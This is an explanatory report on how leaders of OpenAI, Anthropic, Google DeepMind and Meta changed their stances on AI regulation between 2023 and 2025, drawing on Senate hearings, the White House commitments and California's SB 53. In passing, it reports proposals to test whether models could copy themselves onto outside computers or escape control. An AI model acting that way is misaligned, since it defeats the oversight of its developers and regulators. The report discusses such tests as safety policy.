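# How frontier AI company leaders changed their stance on regulation, 2023 to 2025

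## The companies, the kinds of rule and the political setting

In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies asked governments to regulate their industry. Some wanted strict measures, including government licences for the most powerful systems, outside audits, and international action on the risk of human extinction. By 2025 several of the same people, or the companies they ran, were asking for speed, a single light set of national rules in place of separate state laws, and no requirement for government approval before release. Observers disagree about how much the positions changed and why. Some say they barely moved. Others attribute the shift to new evidence about the technology, the change of government in Washington, or the companies' commercial interests.

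The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They learn from very large amounts of text and other data, and can write, program, answer questions and carry out tasks they were not specifically trained for. The four developers that matter most here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

### The companies and who speaks for them

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon became the industry's best-known voice in Washington. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dario Amodei is its chief executive, and Jack Clark, another founder, led its policy work from 2023 to 2025. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Sundar Pichai runs Google.

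Mark Zuckerberg is the founder, chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. More than the other three companies, Meta built its strategy in this period on publishing the weights of its models. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds, so anyone who has them can run a copy. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recount in *Frontier AI Regulation* that Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied, but users had posted them on several websites within a week. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so any rule about what must happen before release affects Meta differently from a company that keeps its weights private.

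Meta also had the most people speaking for it. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, was its president of global affairs. His publisher, Penguin Random House, describes that post in *Nick Clegg* as the company's "chief policy decision-maker". In January 2025 he announced that he would step down and that his deputy Joel Kaplan, a former White House official, would succeed him (Kroet, 2025, *Nick Clegg to step down as Meta's global affairs chief*).

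Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued publicly against strict rules for years, but he did not set company policy. *Yann LeCun's exit highlights tensions in Meta's shifting AI strategy* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that he answered to the chief product officer and, after a reorganisation, to Alexandr Wang, another executive below Zuckerberg. By December 2025 he had announced his departure and was raising money for his own company, as Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune*. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI rules, still lists LeCun's criticism of the European Union's approach under Meta's record on the EU's AI Act. That criticism is good evidence of what a senior scientist believed, but it is evidence of Meta's position only where Meta's own filings agree with it.

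A company's position is easiest to establish from its signed commitments, letters to legislators and responses to government consultations. A chief executive's testimony is almost as reliable, because he can commit the company, although people speak less precisely at a hearing than their lawyers write. Policy chiefs can commit it too. When seven companies made safety pledges at the White House in July 2023, Amodei represented Anthropic, but OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman, and Meta and Google sent their presidents of global affairs, Clegg and Kent Walker (Yao, 2023, *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*).

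Work by employees is weaker evidence of a leader's views. *Frontier AI Regulation* had contributors from both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and discussed government licences at length, but it carried a notice that authorship did not imply endorsement by anyone's employer. Trade groups' positions are weaker evidence still, because a group can take a position that some of its members would not have chosen. The Future of Life Institute records opposition to a New York AI safety bill under Google DeepMind and Meta partly because groups with ties to those companies opposed it. There is a similar but smaller problem with the 2025 policy response that the institute credits to Google DeepMind. It came from the parent company, Google, which Pichai leads, and may not reflect Hassabis's views.

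### Four kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. The standard example is the pledges of 21 July 2023, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all made. In the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to report publicly what their systems can and cannot do. The list is fairly demanding, but *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), by the law firm Jones Day, calls the commitments non-binding, and the White House document sets no penalty for breaking them.

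A transparency rule legally requires companies to publish safety plans, test results or incident reports, but gives no one the power to block a release. Financial reporting rules are a familiar parallel. Anderljung and colleagues note that the US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires companies to disclose specific financial information in quarterly and annual reports. A company can keep trading even if investors dislike what it discloses.

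California applied this approach to AI in September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, a term the law limits to harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the day it releases a new frontier model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties. The law goes further than disclosure by requiring the developer to "comply" with its framework. The developer still chooses what the framework says, but breaking it violates state law.

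In third-party testing, someone outside a company examines its model or its safety work. When the outsider checks against a set standard, the examination is an audit. In finance, for example, a firm draws up its accounts and an independent auditor with access to the books checks them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that disclosure cannot replace such checks for AI, because many important details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret. An outsider who sees only the public product cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

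How useful an audit is depends on what the auditor may see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they equate with the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The researchers consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible. So a company leader who says "audit" could mean anything from a few weeks with a finished model to an inspection of training records, internal decisions and staff.

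The drafting of SB 53 shows how much a transparency rule differs from an audit requirement. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version would have required yearly outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law instead requires a large developer to describe its approach to using outside assessors and to disclose how far they were involved. A developer that involved none could meet the second requirement by saying so.

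Licensing is the strongest kind of rule. It allows a company to develop or release certain models only with a government permit that can be withdrawn, just as a bank needs a licence to operate and its supervisor can withdraw it. Pre-release approval is similar, but requires a government body to clear a particular model before the public can use it. A licence may cover a company or a product, and licensing each new product is nearly the same as pre-release approval.

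Aircraft certification is a familiar example of pre-release approval. *How it Works* (2026), from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the process into seven phases. The manufacturer applies, and the FAA then sets the "certification basis", the rules that the design has to meet. The two sides agree on how the manufacturer will show that it has met each rule. The aircraft then goes through inspections and flight tests before the FAA issues a type certificate, which approves the design, and a separate production certificate, which allows mass manufacture.

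In 2023 AI had no established set of standards against which a regulator could certify a model. Anderljung and colleagues called safety standards for the most advanced models nascent and noted the lack of a robust set of tests for dangerous abilities. Anyone calling for licences was therefore also calling for somebody to write the standards that a licence would enforce. Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and potentially excessive for the systems that existed when they wrote. They also distinguished a licence to release a model, which resembles the approval of a new drug, from a licence to develop one, which they thought might be needed because someone could steal a model before its release.

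The order from weakest to strongest is rough, and it fits testing least well. It assumes that the law requires outside testing, which was not the case in the United States. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by the American and British institutes found safety problems that developers then fixed. But a company could decline to take part, so the arrangement is legally closer to the White House pledges than to an audit requirement.

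### Why "for" or "against" regulation is too coarse

A single Senate hearing could cover most of these options. *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (Brookings, 2023) reports that the May 2023 hearing at which Altman testified covered disclosure, independent audits and licences. A leader who left such a hearing "in favour of regulation" might have meant any of these.

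The companies are just as hard to sort into supporters and opponents of regulation. Anthropic objected to parts of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, but after amendments Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI lobbied EU officials for lighter duties on general-purpose models in the same year that Altman recommended licences to senators. Both examples are in the Future of Life Institute's table of company lobbying. It helps to consider separately how strict a rule is, which models it covers and which government makes it.

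The four kinds of rule describe how strict a rule is. Which models it covers depends on a threshold, and even definitions of "frontier" vary. Anderljung and colleagues apply the word to models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, while Brundage and colleagues apply it to models no more than a year behind the best. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

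A developer can work out before training begins whether a model will cross a computing threshold. However, computing is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, since better data and methods can produce the same ability with less of it. A capability threshold, the level of ability above which a rule begins to apply, addresses the danger more directly but requires testing. Altman described versions of both to the senators and preferred capability, according to the law firm Pillsbury; one possible test was whether a model could help to create new biological agents. The threshold also determines which companies a rule affects. A strict rule with a high threshold may bind four or five companies and exempt every start-up, while a milder rule with a low threshold may burden small firms more than large ones. This is one reason people suspect large companies' proposals of regulatory capture,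 in which a regulated industry shapes the rules to serve its own interest.

The remaining question, which government makes the rule, came to dominate the American debate because Congress passed no general law on frontier models. California passed its own law, SB 53, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) calls a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed amid industry opposition. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom presented the new law as filling a gap that the federal government had left.

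Companies that dislike state rules can ask for preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. A president cannot automatically override state laws by order, and only Congress can preempt them through legislation, according to Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework"* (2025). The order that President Trump signed in December 2025 puts pressure on states instead. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) directs the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, makes states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain broadband funds, and has two White House advisers draft a preemption proposal for Congress. Sidley's *Unpacking the December 11, 2025 Executive Order* describes the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome"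 national framework as consistent with the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

A federal statute that preempts state laws could be stricter than California's, copy it, or set no rules of its own. A company that asks for "one national standard" is saying that it wants the federal government to set the rules, but not how strict they should be.

### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2025

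- **30 November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **16 May 2023:** Altman testifies before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee.
- **21 July 2023:** Seven companies make voluntary commitments at the White House.
- **30 October 2023:** President Biden signs an executive order on AI.
- **29 September 2024:** Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **20 January 2025:** The Chinese company DeepSeek releases its R1 model.
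- **23 January 2025:** President Trump signs the order "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence".
- **8 May 2025:** Altman testifies before the Senate Commerce Committee.
- **1 July 2025:** The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **23 July 2025:** The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan.
- **29 September 2025:** Governor Newsom signs SB 53.
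- **11 December 2025:** President Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.

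## What the leaders asked for in 2023

The main requests came within ten weeks, between Altman's appearance before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023 and Amodei's before the same subcommittee on 25 July. Altman asked for licences, and Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests. Google told the Commerce Department that it preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency, while Meta's leaders defended the open release of model weights.

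### OpenAI: licences for models still to come

Altman made his request in writing and in person, and the written version is milder. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) proposed that the government "should consider a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for anyone developing or releasing models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". Registration only requires a company to tell the government about a model, whereas the government can refuse or revoke a licence. Because he wrote "or", Congress could have followed his written advice by passing a registration law much closer to a transparency rule than to a licence.

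Altman also wanted companies working on the most powerful models to test them before release, with outsiders taking part, and to publish the results. He proposed that the government bring together a broad range of experts and organisations to write the missing safety standards and update them as the technology changed.

In person he was blunter. He left registration out of his opening statement and spoke of licensing and testing together, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Then Senator John Kennedy asked each witness to name, in plain English, two or three reforms they would make as "queen or king for a day". Altman gave three:

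1. A new licensing agency, covering every project above a set level of capability, with the power to withdraw a licence.
2. Safety standards built around tests for dangerous capabilities, which a model would have to pass before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers.
3. Independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency would check whether a model met the standards.

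This combined licensing, pre-release approval and audits. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of the industry, had just asked for something similar. He wanted a safety review before any widespread release, modelled on the approval of new drugs, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

Altman repeated the substance of this answer to other senators, which is stronger evidence of his position than a single reply to a hypothetical question. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power plants and asked whether AI tools should need a licence. Altman agreed, and said that OpenAI had been calling for this. He also agreed that the agency should be able to withdraw a licence, after Graham had pointed out that this could put a company out of business. Altman went further than another witness, Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.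 She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was needed, and that some tools might "potentially" require a licence.

The request was for licensing future models only. When Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for so vast a technology, Altman replied that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He meant it for models approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and he did not know how long that would take.

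The threshold for licensing was less clear. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should count, Altman suggested the ability to help make new biological agents and the ability to persuade people or manipulate their beliefs. Theo persuasion example fits badly with his answer to Hirono, because licensing based on it might have begun very soon. Earlier in the hearing, he had called manipulation by AI one of his greatest concerns, partly because an election was due the following year.

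He was more definite about who should be regulated, telling Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should face lighter rules. He was partly answering in advance the charge that licensing would shut out rivals. In the same answer, he also warned that regulation might slow American industry enough for China "or somebody else" to move faster. He was therefore already raising competition with China in May 2023, while asking for licences.

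Altman also rejected a pause. An open letter that spring had asked developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-4's successor and had no plans to start within six months. But he thought a fixed period was the wrong approach, because nobody would know what to do when it ended. He preferred standards that a model would have to pass, and in this answer he placed them before training, earlier than in his answer to Kennedy.

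Six days after the hearing, Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, addressed international rules in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They used "superintelligence" to mean systems far more capable than even AGI. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

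The founders' main institutional proposal was a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and restrict how widely developers deployed them. The founders thought tracking computing and energy use might make such a scheme workable. Companies could start by adopting parts of it voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. The founders also raised the possibility of an agreement among leading developers to limit how fast AI capability could grow each year, which went further than most company requests in 2023.

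In the same post, the founders wrote that companies and open-source projects working below a "significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They considered the risks of existing systems comparable to those of other internet technologies. This position is in tension with Altman's earlier testimony at the hearing. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked about independent testing labs that would publish scorecards for AI products already on sale, such as ChatGPT, Altman called it a great idea and said that independent audits were very important.

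On licensing, though, Altman took the same position in the testimony and the post. He wanted a strict rule with a high threshold, which a company could fully support in 2023 without having any obligations under it. He did support licensing, but for future models, and OpenAI had already lobbied privately for lighter obligations under the EU's AI Act.

### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to The New York Times' *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*.

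Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed. So did several senior colleagues, including Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; and James Manyika, a senior vice-president in Google's corporate leadership.

Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the statement, but "notably not Meta", according to the organisers' announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*. LeCun's absence stood out because Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award with him, both signed, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted.

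The statement proposes no policy, such as licences, audits, a new agency or a pause, and does not say who should act. This was at least partly deliberate. The Center for AI Safety explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might open up discussion and show how many experts shared the concern. A more specific statement would have drawn fewer signatures. The statement is therefore weak evidence of what the signatories thought about regulation. It shows that three chief executives were willing to say publicly that their technology might threaten human survival, but not that they agreed on what a government should do. Within two weeks it was clear that their companies disagreed about that.

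### Google: existing regulators instead of a new agency

Google set out its view of regulation in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked in April how to hold AI systems accountable. The agency received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023).

Google's filing recommended a "hub-and-spoke approach" instead of a "Department of AI" (quoted in Newsio, *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar*, 2023). The hub would be a central body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency. The spokes would be the regulators that already oversee particular industries, so a bank regulator would deal with AI in lending and a health regulator with AI in medicine. NIST would give these regulators technical guidance on managing AI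 risks, but it is not a regulator (OnMSFT, *Google suggests a hub and spoke framework towards regulating AI*, 2023).

Google argued that AI raises different problems in finance than in health care, and that each industry's regulators understand its problems best. Montgomery had made a related argument to the senators on IBM's behalf, saying the company wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. She added that existing agencies could address present harms without waiting for Congress to create a new one.

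Senators and witnesses had also raised objections at the May hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator Chris Coons said that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses could work when the same tool could write a joke or help with election fraud. Marcus thought the risks were so numerous, and the technology was changing so fast, that a dedicated agency was needed.

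Hirono's objection is the most serious one for frontier models. A bank regulator can examine a lending tool, but a general-purpose model isn't tied to one industry when its developer releases it. It is hard to see which of Google's spokes would have tested such a model for, for example, its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Others who preferred an existing agency wanted one with more authority than NIST. The Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* reports that Consumer Reports recommended the Federal Trade Commission, which already polices much of American commerce.

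In October 2023 Hassabis told the *Guardian* that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. He suggested starting with an international scientific panel like the one on climate, and thought that something like the IAEA, with the power to audit AI systems, might follow one day. That idea was closer to OpenAI's proposal than to Google's filing, but it was tentative, whereas the filing was formal advice to the American government on what to do next. The filing is therefore better evidence of the company's position in 2023.

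### Anthropic: tests that a model must pass

Amodei warned the Senate on 25 July that AI models could help people misuse biology to cause large-scale harm. Anthropic had spent six months studying this risk with biosecurity experts. Some steps in causing such harm require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that existing models could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. If progress continued at the same pace, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them within two to three years.

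He made three recommendations. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from chip-making equipment to finished models, which meant holding companies like his own to strict cybersecurity standards. It should create a "testing and auditing regime" for new and more powerful models. And it should pay for research into how to test them.

The second recommendation was the strictest. Amodei compared future models to cars and aeroplanes, which are useful but can kill people if badly designed. He wanted developers to run a "rigorous battery of safety tests" on each new model, at regular points during training and before release. National security risks would come first, but the tests could also cover bias, privacy, child safety and whether an autonomous system could escape control. In the hearing, he added that outside testers and government security experts should take part, according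 to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*.

A model that failed to meet the standards would stay off the market. Amodei accepted the possible slowdown more openly than the other leaders did. He wrote that developers find AI systems hard to control even when they try, so the standards might cause a "substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards.

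Amodei did not mention licences in his written testimony, although Bengio, who testified beside him, called for them, as did Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In practice, Amodei's position differed less from Altman's than this omission suggests. A law that forbids the release of a model until it passes set tests, overseen by a government body, in effect requires pre-release approval. But Amodei did not propose a permit for the company itself, which a regulator could withdraw.

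He was also flexible about who should run the system. He suggested NIST in writing, but when Hawley asked for his top recommendation, he called himself "agnostic" between a new agency and wider powers for existing ones, as long as it happened quickly. He wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, and thought even 2024 might not be too early, whereas Altman's licensing scheme had no target date.

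Amodei acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to write the tests the plan required. He said the science was "in its infancy" and that developers often had to release a model widely before they could find its bad behaviour. A regulator would then often have to allow a release to learn whether the model was safe to release. To partly address this, Amodei asked for money for measurement research and a way to recall or change a model that passed its tests but later proved dangerous. He told U.S. Senate members that without the research, regulation would be a "rubber stamp", and he expected at least one dangerous model to pass. He also supported a legal duty to report incidents, which he did not think would hold back innovation.

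### Meta: the case for open release

Meta's leaders disagreed with the others first about how dangerous AI was, and then about what to do about it. LeCun was the most outspoken. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, he dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity as ridiculous. He argued that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking how to make a jet engine safe in 1930, when nobody had built one yet, and that engineers later made jet engines very reliable. In October he told the *Financial Times* that regulating AI research and development would be counterproductive.

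On 18 July, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, the successor to the LLaMA model that had spread online earlier in the year. Zuckerberg wrote on Facebook that day that openness helps innovation, because more developers can build on the technology, and improves safety, because more people can examine the software and fix its faults. Clegg told the BBC the next day that the models Meta was releasing fell far short of the autonomous systems people feared, and were in many ways "quite stupid".

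Amodei largely accepted Clegg's point. He told the U.S. Senate hearing that the open models released so far carried relatively limited risks, and that he was not sure he objected to them. He worried about what would happen if companies kept publishing weights as models improved over the next two or three years. So the two companies disagreed less about the models of July 2023 than about how soon dangerous ones would arrive and whether laws had to be in place before they did.

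Zuckerberg's comparison with ordinary open software has a weakness. When outsiders find a fault in a program, the repair protects everyone who installs it, but someone who wants to misuse a model can keep the old copy. Bengio raised a similar problem at the hearing, saying that a model might cost a hundred million dollars to train, but once its weights were public, anyone could adapt it to a harmful purpose very cheaply. As an immediate remedy, he proposed that companies stop releasing the weights of large models.

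Meta was already under some political pressure over LLaMA. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to the company about it, and at the July hearing Blumenthal said Meta had released the first version without much consideration of risk. He acknowledged that the second version came with more documentation of Meta's safety work, but suspected that business considerations were driving the company's choices.

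Meta could not withdraw Llama 2 once it was released, so a regulator that approved the release by mistake could not have undone it. OpenAI kept more control over its best models by offering them only through its own services. Altman explained in his written testimony that it did this partly to monitor misuse.

Meta still did not oppose all regulation. At a private Senate forum in September 2023, Zuckerberg did not ask for licences, but he said that Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards. He also said that the government was ultimately responsible for balancing the interests involved.

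### What the White House commitments required

All four companies did agree to one set of promises. On 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, they joined Amazon, Microsoft and the start-up Inflection in making voluntary commitments at the White House. Testing before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on what models can do were three of eight. The others were to:

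- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses;
- develop ways for people to tell when audio or images come from AI, such as watermarks;
- give priority to research on AI's risks to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as disease and climate change.

The promises about particular models covered only future models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so they did not apply to GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 or the other products available that summer. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same matters came into force.

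The commitments left Meta free to keep publishing its model weights. Companies agreed to protect weights they had chosen not to release, but nothing in the commitments discouraged them from releasing weights. Google could sign without accepting a new agency, and OpenAI and Anthropic could sign and still ask for stricter rules.

The largest gap was that the companies promised to test their models but set no standard that a model had to meet and did not promise to hold back one that did badly. Amodei pointed this out within days and wrote that a law could go further by making the tests compulsory for all models and requiring each to pass before release. Bengio told the senators that the signatories probably disagreed even about what counted as a dangerous system.

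Blumenthal called the commitments an important step, but thought that "voluntary nonspecific commitments are insufficient". For example, he said Anthropic had worked with leading biosecurity experts for months to test for biological risks, while he understood that another company had used graduate students. Both could say that they had tested their models. Amodei declined to criticise any other company, but agreed that testers needed a very high level of expertise.

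A signature on the White House document therefore reveals little about what laws a leader wanted. The four companies' leaders differed only on the stronger kinds of rule, and Altman alone endorsed licensing. A dash in the table means a company's leaders did not ask for that kind of rule in these statements.

| Company | Voluntary commitments | Transparency rule | Third-party testing | Pre-release approval | Licensing |
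|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Publication of test results | Independent audits of powerful models | Yes, above a capability threshold | Yes, above a capability threshold |
| Anthropic | Signed | Duty to report incidents | Yes, by outside and government experts | Yes in effect: models must pass tests before release | – |
| Google DeepMind and Google | Signed | – | Hassabis: perhaps an international auditor one day | – | –; Google preferred existing regulators to a new AI agency |
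| Meta | Signed | – | – | – | –; LeCun opposed regulating research and development |

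## What OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta asked for in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, almost two years after he had asked for a licensing agency, to testify at a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz, opened by praising the light regulation of the internet in the 1990s and complained that many in the AI industry had "foolishly" supported government testing and guidance. Altman said Cruz had inspired him, set aside his prepared remarks and talked about growing up with a computer in St. Louis. He also said he did not want to live in Europe.

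### The question that drew the word "disastrous"

Altman gave his most quoted answer after Cruz attacked California's SB 1047, comparing it to a state motor vehicle office for registering AI models. Cruz asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Both quotations are from the official record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

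Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, a report for the website Tech Policy Press, wrote that Altman had called it disastrous to require developers to vet their systems before release. That is much broader than what Altman told Cruz, who had asked about government approval. Altman did not say that compulsory testing would be a disaster. A vetting rule could leave the testing to the company or an outside firm, without requiring government approval.

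Even on the narrower reading, Altman had reversed himself, because the licences and compulsory tests he had proposed in 2023 were a form of prior approval. He did not suggest a lighter form, although his objection to a "heavy handed" version may have left room for one. In the same answer, he said he was nervous about "standards being set too early" and that the industry needed space to work out its own.

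His reasons, he told Cruz, were that AI systems need computing power, algorithms and data, and that a country that restricts any of them will fall behind. He mentioned rules on training data, infrastructure construction and chip manufacturing. Little of this was about approving finished models. Only his last point came close: if rules stopped American companies from building the products people wanted, people would use better ones from elsewhere.

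Altman argued against approval more directly when Senator Eric Schmitt asked what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI staff had a running joke about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because of the long process before a model could be released there. European users did get some OpenAI features months late. But the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun to apply in May 2025, and they do not include government approval before release. His example shows that European law can delay a product, but it is little evidence about the kind of regime Cruz had described.

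Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said he did not think anybody, even on his side, was proposing European-style advance approval. Altman was rejecting a policy that the committee's Democrats were not defending, although two years earlier he had called for more regulation than some of the senators questioning him.

### Guardrails, standards and outside testers

Schatz then asked whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said it was not, and that "some policy is good". He added that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far and have very bad consequences. This was the closest he came at the hearing to explaining why his position had changed.

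Altman then compared AI to air travel. He said people want products that are generally safe, and that nobody boarding an aeroplane thinks about doing the safety testing themselves. But the FAA must approve an aircraft's design before it can carry passengers, so the comparison supports his 2023 position better than his 2025 one.

Elsewhere in the hearing, Altman told Senator Tim Sheehy that there would of course be rules and that "some guardrails" were needed. He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that regulation should depend on risk. When Cruz asked how to stay ahead of China, Altman included "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" in a list of things America needed. He never described what a sensible rule would require of OpenAI, so it is hard to say how much he was conceding.

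Altman's best-known remark on standards is weak evidence of what he thought about safety standards. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses to say, yes or no, whether the country needed NIST to set standards. Altman replied, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." The other three, from the chipmaker AMD, the computing company CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes. But when Cantwell explained what she meant, her examples were the technical protocols that let different companies' products work together on the internet.

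His later answers are better evidence of the change. He said he was fine with a government body adopting standards once the industry had figured out what they should be, and he warned Senator Ben Ray Luján that a bad standard could set things back. In 2023 he had wanted the government to lead that work, but by 2025 he wanted the companies to develop the standards first and the government to adopt them afterward.

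Altman was warmer about outside testing. Senator John Hickenlooper asked whether voluntary independent evaluations, done by qualified people to a common standard, could help check a company's own tests. Altman said that external testers and "red teamers", who attack a model to find its faults, were a critical part of OpenAI's process and had found many things to improve. In 2023 he had also valued outside experts, but as auditors who would check whether a model met a mandatory standard. This time he did not ask for anything stronger than the voluntary evaluations Hickenlooper described.

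Altman told Senator Cynthia Lummis that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules, and that he wanted one federal framework with a "light touch". Cruz's final question was whether the witnesses would support a ten-year "learning period" for state AI laws or some other form of preemption. The learning period was an early version of the moratorium that the Senate removed from the budget bill that July. Altman said he was not sure what the term meant, but that a single light federal approach sounded great. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, was more open to federal rules. He had earlier warned against approval requirements, but he wanted the federal government to lead on product safety and "pre-release reviews".

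It is harder to explain why Altman did not ask for licences in 2025 given how soon he expected AGI. In 2023 he had proposed licensing only for models approaching AGI, without knowing when they would arrive. In his 2025 prepared statement, he wrote that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's time in office, which had less than four years left. He acknowledged that such models would bring new risks, and asked for more chips, data, energy and supercomputers.

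### The written answers

After the hearing, senators sent Altman further questions, and the Senate Commerce Committee printed the replies in an appendix. Staff usually draft such replies, so they reveal less about Altman himself but are a better guide to the company's policy.

Some of OpenAI's written answers were more favourable to government standards than Sam Altman's spoken answers at the hearing. Asked how NIST could help, OpenAI suggested that it improve the science of measuring what models can do, give the industry a common vocabulary for safety and security, and work to reconcile different countries' rules for managing frontier model risks. OpenAI also called its work with the AI Safety Institute, soon to become CAISI, a good model of how a "voluntary partnership" could protect national security, but it did not propose making testing compulsory.

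Some of OpenAI's other answers did not fully address the question. When Senator Roger Wicker asked whether the government should ban AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, OpenAI replied that its systems had robust guardrails and that it designed its models not to have an agenda. In 2023, Altman had suggested two capabilities as triggers for licensing, one of which was the ability to persuade people.

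Schatz asked whether OpenAI still maintained its 2023 White House commitments. OpenAI replied that it "continues to prioritize the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology", without saying yes or no. When he asked the same about the safety commitments companies had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul, OpenAI said plainly that it remained committed to fulfilling them. The different wording may be accidental, or it may reflect how the White House commitments had become associated with President Biden, but the appendix gives no way to tell.

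### The March submissions: preemption and what OpenAI offered for it

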